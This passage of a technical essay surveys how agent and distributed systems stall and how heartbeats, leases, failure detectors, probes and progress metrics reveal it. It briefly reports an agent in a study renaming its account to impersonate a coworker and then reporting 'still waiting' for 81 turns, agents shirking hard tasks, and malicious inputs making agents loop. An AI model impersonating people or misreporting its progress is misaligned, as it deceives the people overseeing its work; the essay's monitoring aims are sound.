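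Even when the lock worked correctly, it slowed everything down. A second account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that 20 agents fell to the throughput of one to three and spent most of their time waiting. This is lock contention, where work continues but far below capacity. More detailed prompts didn't help, and agents rarely used a tool that let them wait explicitly for another agent's work.

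The loss of 17 or more agents' worth of work would show up in completed tasks per agent and in the share of time agents spend waiting for locks, but not in any error rate.

Giving agents separate roles solved many of these problems, but a later design introduced another. A single lead agent, the executor, had to plan, launch workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was done. It slept at random, stopped launching workers and declared the project complete too soon. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once, and the final design split planning from execution again. A stall in one lead agent can idle hundreds of healthy workers without raising their error rates.

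An agent can also wait for a reply that nobody is going to send. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes. A monitor that counts turns would have classed this agent as busy.

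Sometimes a system stalls because it is waiting for the user to reply. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shortened a long conversation and left the agent's recent edits out of the summary. The agent then made a new plan and stopped mid-task to wait for input. The user had to reread the conversation and inspect the files to tell whether the task was finished. A harness could mark each pause as "finished" or "waiting for you" and alert the user when it has been waiting too long.

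### Busy: repetition

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard early source of figures on repetition. The researchers labelled failures in 1,642 runs using MAST, a scheme of 14 failure types. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the labelled failures, not recognising that the task was over made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%. These figures are now out of date because the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

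Wang and colleagues applied the same labels to 95 failed runs and found repeated steps in 33 and early stopping in 22. A language model did the labelling. The runs came from older public collections, so the behaviour they show is older than the study.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) measures the work wasted in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using models from 2025. It marks the point in each run after which the agent did not recover. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after that point. In 15%, the agent mostly kept repeating the same approach, and those runs accounted for 29% of all wasted steps. In another 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39%. Runs of this second kind are harder to detect because each repair can be new and plausible.

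An agent can choose well at each step and still repeat itself without making progress. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested a small decision model, Jev, on 200 requests that each needed one tool from a short list, and Jev picked the right tool every time. Jev then attempted 334 longer tasks in three simulated environments. The paper counted a step as repeated if the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice.

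| Environment | Tasks | Tasks with repeated steps | Of those, failed | Repeated share of steps in failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 44 | 30 | 48% |
| MapReader | 100 | 64 | 61 | 88% |
| Cooking | 100 | 51 | 44 | 77% |

A monitor of tool-choice errors would have approved of Jev on the first test and given no hint of the second result.

Repetition doesn't prove that a system has stalled, though. In the table, 24 of the 159 tasks with repeated steps succeeded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so for that model repetition was, if anything, slightly associated with success. An agent may have a sound reason to reread a file or run the same test after a change. Extreme cases are easier to judge. *iOSWorld* attributes 60 of 119 failures of an open model, Qwen3.5, to loops, including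 a loop of 38 identical swipes. Repetition detectors therefore need more than a count of similar actions.

The harness can cause the loop too. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects, reported 74 potential endless loops and found failures in 47 projects. In a typical case, the harness asks the model for a plan, fails to read the answer and asks again, with no limit on attempts. The error rate rises if each malformed answer counts as an error, but it falls, as it did during the shop agent's 500 searches, if the harness logs only that the model responded.

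### Busy: overload and livelock

Engineers met busy stalls long before language models existed. Mogul and Ramakrishnan, in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* (1997), studied ordinary computers that forwarded network traffic. Each arriving packet could trigger an interrupt, which makes the processor leave its current work and receive the packet. Receiving had absolute priority over forwarding. When packets arrived fast enough, the processor spent all its time receiving them and then discarding them because the queue of packets waiting to be forwarded was already full.

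They called this state receive livelock. A simplified model shows how it develops. Let *c* be the processor time needed to receive a packet, *d* the time needed to forward it, and *λ* the number of packets arriving per second. Receiving uses a share *cλ* of the processor and leaves 1 − *cλ* for forwarding, so

packets forwarded per second = min(*λ*, (1 − *cλ*)/*d*).

This reaches its maximum at *λ* = 1/(*c* + *d*) and falls to zero at *λ* = 1/*c*. Mogul and Ramakrishnan's test machine, which also ran a filtering program, forwarded packets more slowly once they arrived faster than 2,000 per second, and forwarded none at about 6,000. Those two figures give a *c* of about 0.17 milliseconds and a *d* of about 0.33. At 4,000 packets per second, the machine would then forward about 1,000 per second, half its maximum.

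Whether the system appears to be making progress depends on where the operator counts packets. The number received keeps rising while the number forwarded falls to zero. Engineers call the first throughput and the second useful throughput, or goodput. Mogul and Ramakrishnan counted packets at the output. Their fix included refusing new packets while a queue was full, so that the machine finished processing the packets it had already accepted.

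Receive livelock ends once traffic drops, but a deadlock persists, and so do some overloads. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes these overloads, drawing on years of experience running large services. A trigger starts the overload, and the system's own response keeps it going after the trigger has gone.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Some background activity cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background activity stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests per second are still arriving, so the timeouts and retries continue. The paper attributes four of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade to failures of this type.

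Brooker (2021) explains why the service can look healthy from inside. It keeps completing requests at full speed after the clients have given up on them, so throughput is high but goodput, the rate of useful completions, is zero.

The same could happen to the ticket agent. Suppose 25 tickets normally arrive per hour and the agent can answer 40. It restarts in the morning with 140 waiting, so a new customer faces a wait of three and a half hours. If every customer writes again after half an hour, 50 tickets arrive per hour. The queue then grows by ten an hour, and the agent may never catch up even if it makes no errors.

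### The AWS lease manager

During the October 2025 AWS outage, the system that launches new virtual machines stopped making progress. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server and must check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. A server without an active lease can't take new virtual machines.

The checks depend on DynamoDB, a database service that became unreachable at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October. Leases expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines that were already running continued to run normally.

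DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 AM, and the manager began to renew the leases. It had so many to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued further attempts behind them. In AWS's words, it "was unable to make forward progress". Engineers had no recovery procedure for this state and tried several fixes. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied its queues and let new attempts finish in time. By 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered, every server had a lease again.

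The delay then spread to the system that sets up network connections for new virtual machines, which had its own backlog and did not return to normal speed until 10:36. Engineers began lifting the request limits at 11:23, and launches were fully normal at 1:50 PM.

Error-rate monitoring could detect this problem because customers' launch requests failed. But until 5:28 customers received "insufficient capacity" errors, although the servers existed and lacked only leases. A graph of active leases beside attempted renewals would have shown the fault directly, with attempts piling up while the number of leases failed to recover. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Amazon employees, describes the general pattern, in which retries or error handling keep a system from working through its backlog, and the backlog causes more retries and error handling.

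### Busy: duplicated work and easy work

Adding agents doesn't help if they all work on the same task. In Carlini's project, 16 agents wrote a compiler. While it was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could pick a different one to work on. Each agent claimed its task by writing a small file, so that no two agents would choose the same test.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was effectively a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The claim files presumably didn't help because there was only one task to claim.

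Carlini used GCC, a compiler known to work, to divide the task. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the files built with the new compiler, and further runs could narrow it down. Different agents then found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Similarly, Cursor's agents converged on single errors while every change had to be fully correct, a rule that Lin later relaxed.

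Each duplicate fix can be correct, so all 16 agents look productive when measured by errors, or even by the number of fixes. Counting distinct bugs closed, or kernel files that now compile, would show that together they made at most one agent's worth of progress.

Agents can also spend their time on easy, unimportant work. When Cursor replaced the locks with a method that rejected conflicting changes, its agents still avoided the difficult tasks. They made small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for a feature from start to finish. Lin describes work "churning for long periods of time without progress". Vague instructions similarly led agents to pursue obscure browser features in depth.

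Testing can also become busywork. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, and gave them a faster option that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that 28% of the agents in the runs they studied spent most of their remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome.

Sticking to easy work can improve the error rate, just as declining hard tickets can. This kind of stall is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide in advance which work matters. A short list of required features, with the age of each unfinished item, would have shown Cursor's problem better than a count of changes.

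### Stalls that outsiders cause

An outsider can deliberately cause some of these stalls. Agents read web pages, messages and files written by strangers, and such text can lead an agent to repeat work or prolong it needlessly. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for groups of agents, links malicious inputs to repeated steps and exhausted resources. The risk predates agents. Mogul and Ramakrishnan warned that anyone able to send enough packets could use receive livelock to shut a service down. Such an attack may not cause any failed calls, so progress signals matter for security too.

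The table lists the stalls by what the system is doing in the meantime.

| State | Stall | What an error-rate monitor shows | Signal that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Crash | At most a few errors, then no data | The process stops sending a regular signal |
| Idle | Hung call | Nothing, because the call hasn't returned | Age of the oldest open call |
| Idle | Work never started | Nothing | Age of the oldest item, read from the queue |
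| Idle | Stopped early | A success | A separate check of the result |
| Waiting | Deadlock | Nothing, or lock timeouts | A circle of agents holding and wanting locks |
| Waiting | Lock contention | Few or no errors | Time spent waiting; tasks completed per agent |
| Waiting | Missing reply | Successful calls | Age of the unanswered request |
| Busy | Repetition | Often a falling error rate | Repeated actions that leave the state unchanged |
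| Busy | Overload or livelock | Little from inside; timeouts or misleading errors for clients | Useful completions compared with work attempted |
| Busy | Duplicated work | Successful changes | Distinct problems solved |
| Busy | Easy work only | A low error rate | Age of unfinished items on a list of required work |

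## Heartbeats, watchdog timers and health probes

The simplest way to detect a stall is to require a regular signal and act when it stops. This needs only a clock, not a definition of useful work or a model of the system. But the signal shows only that the code sending it is still running, and that code may have little to do with the work.

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to keep restarting. Many of the small computers inside machines have one on the chip to reset them when the program hangs, because nobody is there to press a reset button.

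1. The timer starts counting down from a set interval, usually between ten milliseconds and a minute or so. Many designs wait until the computer has booted. Otherwise a slow boot could outlast the timer, which would reboot the computer, and the cycle would repeat forever.
2. While the program runs normally, it resets the timer to the full interval at regular points in its work. Engineers call this kicking the watchdog.
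3. If the program crashes or hangs, the kicks stop and the timer reaches zero.
4. The timer triggers a corrective action. Usually it reboots the computer, and in machinery it may first switch off motors and heaters.

Some watchdogs have two stages, because a reboot destroys evidence of what went wrong. When the first stage expires, the program gets a warning and a short time to save a record of its state. When the second expires, the computer reboots whether or not the program has saved it.

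Another variant accepts a kick only within a set time window, so a kick that comes too early also counts as a fault. This catches a program stuck in a tight loop that includes the kick, which an ordinary watchdog would miss.

### Heartbeats over a network

A process monitored from another machine sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, and the monitor restarts its countdown each time one arrives. A heartbeat can be missing because the process has failed or because the network has lost or delayed the message, so most monitors allow a few misses before they raise an alarm.

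Suppose each process sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1% of them independently. The chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A monitor that raises an alarm after three consecutive misses will therefore raise 8,640 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.009 false alarms per process per day.

| Misses in a row before an alarm | False alarms per process per day | Across 1,000 processes | Time to detect a crash |
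|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 86,000 | 0–10 s |
| 2 | 0.86 | 860 | 10–20 s |
| 3 | 0.009 | 9 | 20–30 s |

The third miss comes between 20 seconds after a crash, if the process crashes just before a heartbeat is due, and 30 seconds after, if it has just sent one. The monitor also has to allow a little time for messages to travel. Requiring each extra miss adds ten seconds to the detection time and removes 99% of the remaining false alarms, so three misses looks like a good choice.

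But real networks don't lose messages independently. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. The network lost 0.4% of the 5.8 million messages. If the losses had been independent, they would have formed about 23,000 separate gaps, nearly all a single heartbeat long. Instead there were 814, and the longest lasted about two minutes, although the sending machine never stopped.

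The five longest gaps each lasted more than 50 seconds. A monitor on that link with 10-second heartbeats and the three-miss rule would have raised at least five false alarms in the week, or 0.7 a day. That is about 80 times the figure in the table, even though the link lost fewer messages than assumed there. The network inside a modern data centre is far better than an intercontinental link in 2004, but its failures also come in bursts. When a switch restarts, the monitor stops receiving heartbeats from every process behind it at once, and it should probably report one network fault instead of 1,000 dead processes.

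### Leases

A missed heartbeat means that a process may have died, and someone then has to decide what to do with the resources it held. A lease settles this in advance. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time. The rights lapse unless the holder renews the lease.

Leases were designed for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer that holds a 10-second lease on a file can read its own copy without contacting the server. If another computer tries to change the file, the server first requests approval from each leaseholder. If a leaseholder has crashed and can't reply, the server waits for its lease to run out, which takes at most 10 seconds, and then allows the change.

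The holder gets slightly less time than the server grants. If *t*ₛ is the term at the server, *m* the time the lease takes to reach the holder and *ε* an allowance for clocks that disagree, the holder may rely on the lease for

*t* = max(0, *t*ₛ − *m* − *ε*).

Without the allowance, a holder with a slow clock could go on using a file after the server had given it to someone else.

A short lease limits the harm from a crash but needs frequent renewal. Using a recording of file use on their own system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a 10-second lease would remove 90% of the messages needed to check with the server at every read. Total server traffic would then be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so there was little reason to make the term longer.

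The shop could lease tickets to its agents for ten minutes, and the harness would renew each lease while the agent works. If the harness crashes, the lease expires and the ticket goes back into the queue, so nobody has to diagnose the crash first. The same arrangement would have freed the locks that failed agents kept in Cursor's project.

An agent that is slow but still running may lose its lease without detecting it and send a reply after a second agent has already answered. The step that sends the reply must therefore check that the lease is still valid, much as the computers in Gray and Cheriton's system check before they use a local copy.

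### Why a slow process looks like a dead one

No choice of timeout removes this problem. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied systems with no upper limit on how long a message or a processing step may take. Suppose a monitor declares a process dead after *T* seconds of silence. In one run, the process crashed at the start. In another, it is healthy but its messages take longer than *T*. After *T* seconds the monitor has received nothing in either run, so it must treat both runs the same way. If it declares the process dead, it is wrong in the second run. A larger *T* fails in the same way when messages take longer still, and a monitor that waits forever never detects the crash.

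Chandra and Toueg responded by asking what a monitor that sometimes makes mistakes can still guarantee. They call such a monitor an unreliable failure detector. Each process has one, which lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed and can add or remove names at any time. Chandra and Toueg describe detectors by two kinds of property.

Completeness concerns the crashes a detector must catch. In the strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process and never stops suspecting it. In the weak form, for each crashed process, at least one working process does so. The difference matters little, because processes can turn weak completeness into strong by sending one another their lists of suspects.

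Accuracy limits false suspicions. Strong accuracy means the detector never suspects a process before it crashes, and weak accuracy means there is at least one working process it never suspects. Each also has an "eventual" version, which has to hold only after some point in time. Combining the two forms of completeness with the four of accuracy gives eight classes of detector.

A detector needs both completeness and accuracy, since it could be perfectly complete by suspecting every process all the time, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting any. In the terms used earlier, completeness is a liveness property and strong accuracy is a safety property, so a monitor can fail in the same two ways as the system it watches.

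Chandra and Toueg also describe how to build a detector from timeouts. Every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. When a message arrives from a suspected process, the detector removes the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that process. If message delays have some limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. In practice, however, a timeout that only grows makes later crashes slower to detect.

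Their advice about what should depend on the detector is more useful to an operator. They designed their algorithms so that if the detector keeps making mistakes, the processes may never reach a decision (a loss of liveness), but they never reach conflicting ones (a loss of safety). An older system called Isis forced any suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. The shop could do something similar by withdrawing a silent agent's permission to send replies before giving the ticket to another agent.

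### Phi, a graded alarm

A fixed timeout gives a yes-or-no answer, and the right timeout depends on how that answer will be used. Discarding the unfinished work of a machine that might be dead does much more harm than pausing new work to it. Hayashibara and colleagues proposed a detector that outputs a level of suspicion, called *φ* (phi), and lets each user choose a threshold.

The detector records how much time passed between recent heartbeats, keeping the last 1,000 in their tests, and computes the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of those gaps. Let *T*last be the time of the latest heartbeat. Then

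*φ*(*t*now) = −log₁₀ *P*later(*t*now − *T*last),

where *P*later(*t*) is the probability that a heartbeat comes more than *t* seconds after the one before it. The detector computes this as 1 − *F*(*t*), with *F* the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If the model fits, an alarm at *φ* = 1 has about a 10% chance of being a mistake that a late heartbeat will expose. At *φ* = 2 the chance is 1%, and at *φ* = 3 it is 0.1%.

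Suppose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average. With the same settings, *φ* reaches 3 after 11.5 seconds of silence on a steady network (standard deviation 0.5 seconds) and after 16.2 seconds on an erratic one (standard deviation 2 seconds).

Hayashibara and colleagues suggest that a program that hands out jobs to workers should respond to a silent worker in stages. At a low threshold it stops sending the worker new jobs, at a moderate one it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high one it removes the worker.

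In the week of recordings, the rate of false suspicions dropped as the threshold *φ* rose from 0.5 to 2, and dropped again between 8 and 12, where a single lost heartbeat no longer triggered an alarm. A threshold of 8 nominally means one mistake in a hundred million, but single lost heartbeats still triggered alarms at that level because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to a gap twice the usual length. The thresholds are therefore best tuned on real data rather than read as probabilities.

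Phi performed about as well as an earlier adaptive detector. It was slightly better at quick detection and slightly worse at cautious detection, but it is more flexible. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documents the same formula in a current toolkit for distributed programs, which sends a heartbeat every second by default.

### A heartbeat from the wrong thread

The shop's harness stopped working without crashing, a possibility that all of this theory excludes. A program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that proceed independently, and developers often give the heartbeat its own thread so that long tasks don't delay it. If the work thread hangs, the heartbeat thread keeps sending heartbeats. Similarly, if a separate thread renews a lease, a hung agent can keep its ticket indefinitely.

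The remedy is to send the heartbeat from the work loop at the end of each cycle. In the shop, each cycle would check the queue, handle any ticket and record the result. The harness also has to send the heartbeat when the queue is empty, or a quiet night will look like a stall. If several workers share a process, each needs its own heartbeat, because a shared one could continue from one healthy worker while the others are stalled.

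The timeout must then exceed the longest normal cycle. If a difficult ticket can take eight minutes, the shop might set the alarm at ten minutes. When the routine hung at 23:40, that alarm would have gone off by 23:50. The 30-minute reply rule could not have reported a late ticket until 00:35.

*ProgressWatch* describes a version of this for Bernstein, which is software that launches command-line coding agents. Bernstein watches each agent's session log file. If the file hasn't grown for 120 seconds, Bernstein reports a stall, and after 300 seconds it can kill the agent. The 120-second threshold is too short for the slowest models if the log grows only at the end of a step. At the time of writing, the documentation lists log watching for only one of six coding tools. For the other five, Bernstein detects only that the process has exited, so this method would miss a hang.

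Sending the heartbeat from inside the work loop catches a loop that has stopped, but not one that keeps running without making progress. The agent that searched the order history 500 times would have sent a heartbeat after each search. Sending one only after each finished ticket would expose that agent, but the signal would then be a measure of completed work more than a heartbeat, and someone would have to define "finished".

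### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the kind of failure the shop had overnight, drawing on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users observes that it is unhealthy while its own monitoring shows it as healthy. In the shop, it was the customers who could see the problem.

In one Azure case, a virtual machine lost its connection to the outside network, for instance because of a faulty driver. The manager that monitored it received heartbeats through a program on the same physical host, which could reach the virtual machine without that network. The heartbeats kept arriving, so the problem went unaddressed until a customer complained.

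Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. An Azure storage server was running out of space, but because of a reporting bug, the software that assigned data to servers didn't receive this information. It kept sending data to the server, which crashed, rebooted and received more. After repeated reboots, a failure detector took the server out of service. That put more pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way.

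Adding spare equipment doesn't reliably help either. If a request goes out to *m* servers, each through one of *n* central switches chosen at random, the chance that it crosses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ, which is 96% for 16 switches and 50 servers. A crashed switch does little damage because the network routes traffic around it, but a switch that silently drops some packets stays in use and can delay nearly every request. A network with more switches is more likely to contain one that drops packets this way.

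Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health instead of only a heartbeat, and measuring something close to what users experience. They add that heavy probing can burden a system that is already struggling. Their claim that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents is based on their own experience at Azure, and they published no count.

### Watchdogs that imitate the program

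*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examined 100 serious bug reports from five widely used server programs, choosing cases in which part of a program had failed while the process stayed up. In 48 of them, some function was stuck while the process could still answer heartbeats on time. Another 17 involved operations that had become extremely slow. In 68 cases the process could not recover without a restart or a repair, and developers took a median of six days and five hours to diagnose the cause.

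The sample shows how partial failures look, but not how common they are compared with crashes, because Lou and colleagues discarded the crashes.

They then built a tool, OmegaGen, that produces a different kind of watchdog. The tool reads a program's source code and finds the loops that run for as long as the program does. From those loops it picks out the operations most likely to fail in production, such as writing to a disk, waiting for a lock or sending a message. It discards the rest, including arithmetic and sorting, which ordinary testing can cover. It turns the selected operations into small checks that run alongside the main program in the same process.

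Each check uses a copy of the data that the main program is working on. If the program is saving a record to a disk, the check saves the same record to a test file on that disk. When the disk hangs, the check hangs too, and a timer reports it after four seconds. The report names the operation that got stuck, which a missed heartbeat can't do.

To test the method, Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures in six programs.

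| Method | Failures detected, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The programs' own heartbeats | 0 |
| Best of four other detectors | 11 |
| All four other detectors together | 14 |
| Imitating watchdogs | 20 |

The median detection time was 4.2 seconds, presumably mostly because of the four-second timer. The watchdogs also narrowed down the location of the fault for 18 of the failures. They later exposed a previously unknown bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers.

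The result is strong but slightly overstates how well the automatic part of the method works. Seven of the 22 failures came from the 100 reports that had guided the design, and eight of the 20 detections depended on rules written for the particular program. In one of the two missed failures, a server retried the same impossible assignment forever. The faulty step mainly built a data structure in memory, so OmegaGen had classified it as safe and left it out of the checks.

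The watchdogs raised no false alarms in 12 hours of steady running. Under heavy load or with minor faults, up to 1.2% of checks raised false alarms, and repeating or confirming a failed check cut this to at most 0.07%. At that rate, one check running every second under such conditions would still produce about 60 false reports a day. The watchdogs also reduced the programs' throughput by 5% to 6.6%.

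OmegaGen works on Java programs, but a team could write such a check for a harness by hand. The shop's check would look at the next ticket in the queue every minute, without removing it, using the same code and connection as the real fetching routine. If a dead connection caused the hang at 23:40, the check would have hung too. These watchdogs are weak at detecting wrong results that produce no error, so they won't show whether the agent's replies are any good.

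### Health probes in Kubernetes

Many agents run under Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and restarts programs across a group of machines. Its supervisor on each machine regularly probes the program instead of waiting for the program to send a heartbeat. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds of probe.

- When a liveness probe fails, Kubernetes kills the program and normally restarts it. The documentation's example is a deadlock.
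- When a readiness probe fails, the program keeps running but Kubernetes stops sending it requests. This suits a program that is still loading data or is temporarily overloaded.
- A startup probe holds back the other two until the program has finished starting, which solves the same problem as a watchdog timer that waits for the computer to boot.

By default, Kubernetes probes a program every 10 seconds, allows one second for a response and acts after three failures in a row. It therefore takes about 20 to 30 seconds to detect that a program has stopped responding, and may then give the program another 30 seconds to shut down.

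The meaning of a successful probe depends on what the developer chose to test. One kind succeeds if the program accepts a network connection. Another succeeds on any web response with a status code from 200 to 399, whatever the response contains. If the developer defines no probe, Kubernetes counts the result as a success. A more useful probe for the shop would run a short command that fails if the work loop last completed a cycle more than ten minutes ago.

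If a liveness probe tests everything the program needs, including the model provider, an outage at the provider will make every copy of the agent fail its probe and restart. The restarts repair nothing and interrupt any work that could have continued. Kubernetes recommends testing outside services only in the readiness probe, and warns that badly designed liveness probes can cause cascading failures. Under heavy load, a working program may take more than a second to respond, and restarting it shifts its load to the remaining copies, which then fail too.

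Readiness probes help less with agents that fetch their own work. A failed probe stops Kubernetes from sending requests to the program, but the shop's harness takes tickets from a queue and can keep taking them after a probe fails. The harness has to check its own readiness before each fetch.

### When one processor stops a training run

A hang is especially expensive during the training of a large AI model, because one hung processor can leave thousands of others waiting. In each step, every processor computes a correction to the model from its own share of the data, and the processors then combine their corrections in a joint operation that can't finish until all of them have contributed.

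No processor reports an error, because the operation is still in progress on each one. The processes are alive, and a separate thread on every machine keeps sending heartbeats. The usual utilization metric may stay near 100%, since a processor waiting in a joint operation often keeps checking for the missing data. The graph of the model's training error stops getting new points. With 10,000 processors, a ten-minute stall wastes about 1,670 processor-hours.

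Lou and colleagues found the same pattern on a small scale in HDFS, a file storage system. A standby server made a call to the active server, which had frozen without crashing. The call never returned, so the standby could not take over.

The best heartbeat for a training run is the completion of a step. Steps tend to take nearly the same time, which suits a detector like phi. If steps average 20 seconds with a standard deviation of half a second, a minute without a completed step almost certainly indicates a fault. Steps that also save a copy of the model take longer, so the monitor should compare them only with one another.

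Training software commonly gives each joint operation a watchdog that aborts it after a time limit. This turns a hang into an error that other tools can handle. It doesn't identify the faulty processor, however, because every waiting processor reaches the limit at about the same time. If one processor in 10,000 stalls, the other 9,999 report a timeout even though they are healthy.

To help engineers find the faulty processor, each processor can number its joint operations and record which it has entered. Suppose 9,999 processors have entered operation 5,001, but processor 613 finished operation 5,000 and never entered the next. Engineers would then investigate processor 613. If all 10,000 have entered operation 5,001, the fault probably lies in the exchange itself, such as a bad network link, and engineers need records of how much data each processor has sent and received.

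This is harder in large runs, which divide the processors into overlapping groups, each with its own joint operations. One group can be waiting for a member that is waiting in another group, so the hang spreads and most of the stuck processors are several steps removed from the cause. Engineers have to trace the waits back to a processor that isn't waiting for another.

If the records don't show which machine is faulty, the engineers can stop the run and test the machines in pairs. Each pair performs a small joint operation, and the pair that contains the faulty machine fails. Each member of that pair then repeats the test with a machine from a pair that passed, and the new pair that fails contains the faulty machine. If only one machine is faulty, two short rounds are enough for any number of machines, although they may miss a fault that appears only under full load.

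A false alarm also wastes a lot of work here, because aborting a healthy run sends all 10,000 processors back to the last saved copy of the model. If the run saves a copy every 30 minutes, an abort loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 processor-hours, plus the time to restart. A two-stage watchdog works well in this case. After one minute without a completed step, it records what every processor is doing, which takes almost no computation, and it aborts the run only if there is still no progress.

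## Measuring completed work

A training run has an obvious unit of work, the completed step, but the shop has to choose its own. An agent that searches one order history 500 times would pass any activity check, so the shop needs a progress signal, a measurement meant to change only when the system does useful work.

One reasonable unit of completed work is a ticket for which the mail server has accepted a reply to the right customer. Staff can read a daily sample to check that the replies are correct. Counting replies at the mail server keeps the figure independent of the harness, as counting arrivals at the web form does.

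### Why activity is a poor measure

Most harnesses already log tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), tool calls and code commits. These counts and the size of the log don't reliably measure progress, because they all keep rising while an agent repeats itself. Commits seem closer to results, but an agent can split one fix into ten commits or undo an earlier fix. Carlini's agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks, including those they used to overwrite one another's fixes for the same bug.

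Activity metrics are useful for detecting when an agent has stopped working. If tickets are waiting and the agent has used no tokens for ten minutes, it is probably idle or hung.

Google's engineering guide *Data Processing Pipelines* describes a case at the music service Spotify in which software acted on the wrong measure. In the system that collects records of what listeners do and delivers them to storage, an automatic scaler added machines when processor use rose. If machines used processor time without doing any work, the scaler started more of them, and without a limit it would have taken all the capacity it could find. Spotify now caps the number of machines and throttles any component that uses the processor without doing useful work, which requires a separate measure of useful work.

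### Completions, ages and backlogs

A count of completed tickets per hour reveals any stall that stops all output, whether the agent is idle or busy. It does not reveal neglected tickets, because an agent that completes 59 easy tickets an hour and never works on the sixtieth still has a normal count.

The age of the oldest waiting ticket shows whether an agent is neglecting tickets. *Care and Feeding of Data Processing Pipelines*, the abstract of a USENIX talk by a Google engineer, recommends this measure for pipelines, chains of programs that process data in stages. Engineers can't judge a pipeline by the errors and delays of user requests, as they would a website. The measure misses tickets that the agent closed without answering, because those have left the queue.

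The age also depends on which clock the shop uses. Spotify timestamps each record when its servers receive it, because a phone can hold records for up to 30 days while offline and its owner can change the phone's clock. If the shop leases tickets to agents, a ticket that crashes every agent that opens it will return to the queue each time its lease expires. If the queue gives it a new timestamp each time, its measured age will keep resetting, so the shop has to measure age from when the customer submitted the form.

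Backlog growth, the arrival rate minus the completion rate, is good for revealing slowdowns. If 60 tickets arrive each hour and the agent answers 50, completions look steady while the backlog grows by 10 tickets an hour. But growth is zero whenever the two rates match, even if 140 customers are already waiting, so operators should also track the size of the backlog.

All three measures fail if the web form breaks. No tickets reach the queue, so none wait and the queue doesn't grow, which looks the same as a quiet day at the shop.

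### Results that should exist by now

Some work produces an output on a schedule. Suppose the shop's agent also writes an hourly summary of complaints for the warehouse. Freshness is the age of the newest data in such an output. Google Cloud's *Data processing services* recommends correctness and freshness as the main indicators for this kind of work, instead of availability and response time. A freshness target can limit the age of the oldest data, the time since a job last succeeded, or the time taken to process a given share of the data. Google's example of the third kind is a game that shows 99% of relevant player actions on its scoreboard within 30 minutes.

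A freshness check catches a job that never starts. If it looks only at when the file last changed, it can miss a job that keeps rewriting the file with old contents, so the monitor should read the newest ticket time inside the file. An hour without tickets then looks like a stall, unless the job writes a line such as "no tickets up to 03:00".

A freshness alarm doesn't always mean that the late stage is at fault. Google's guide recommends that a stage wait when its input is incomplete, because stale data is almost always better than wrong data. When a stage is late for this reason, the problem to fix is upstream.

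Reconciliation compares the jobs that should have run with those that did. Spotify stores its records in one folder per hour for each type of event, so its monitor has a predictable set of folders to check for. If the folder for 13:00 to 14:00 closes at 14:53, the delay is 53 minutes. Spotify also compares the number of records published with the number delivered each day, which catches partial losses even when every folder arrives. Reconciliation can miss a failed job if the list of expected jobs comes from the same scheduler that failed to start it, because the job may be missing from both sides of the comparison.

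Reconciliation also ignores content. The Spotify team compares its service to the post, which should deliver mail on time and unopened.

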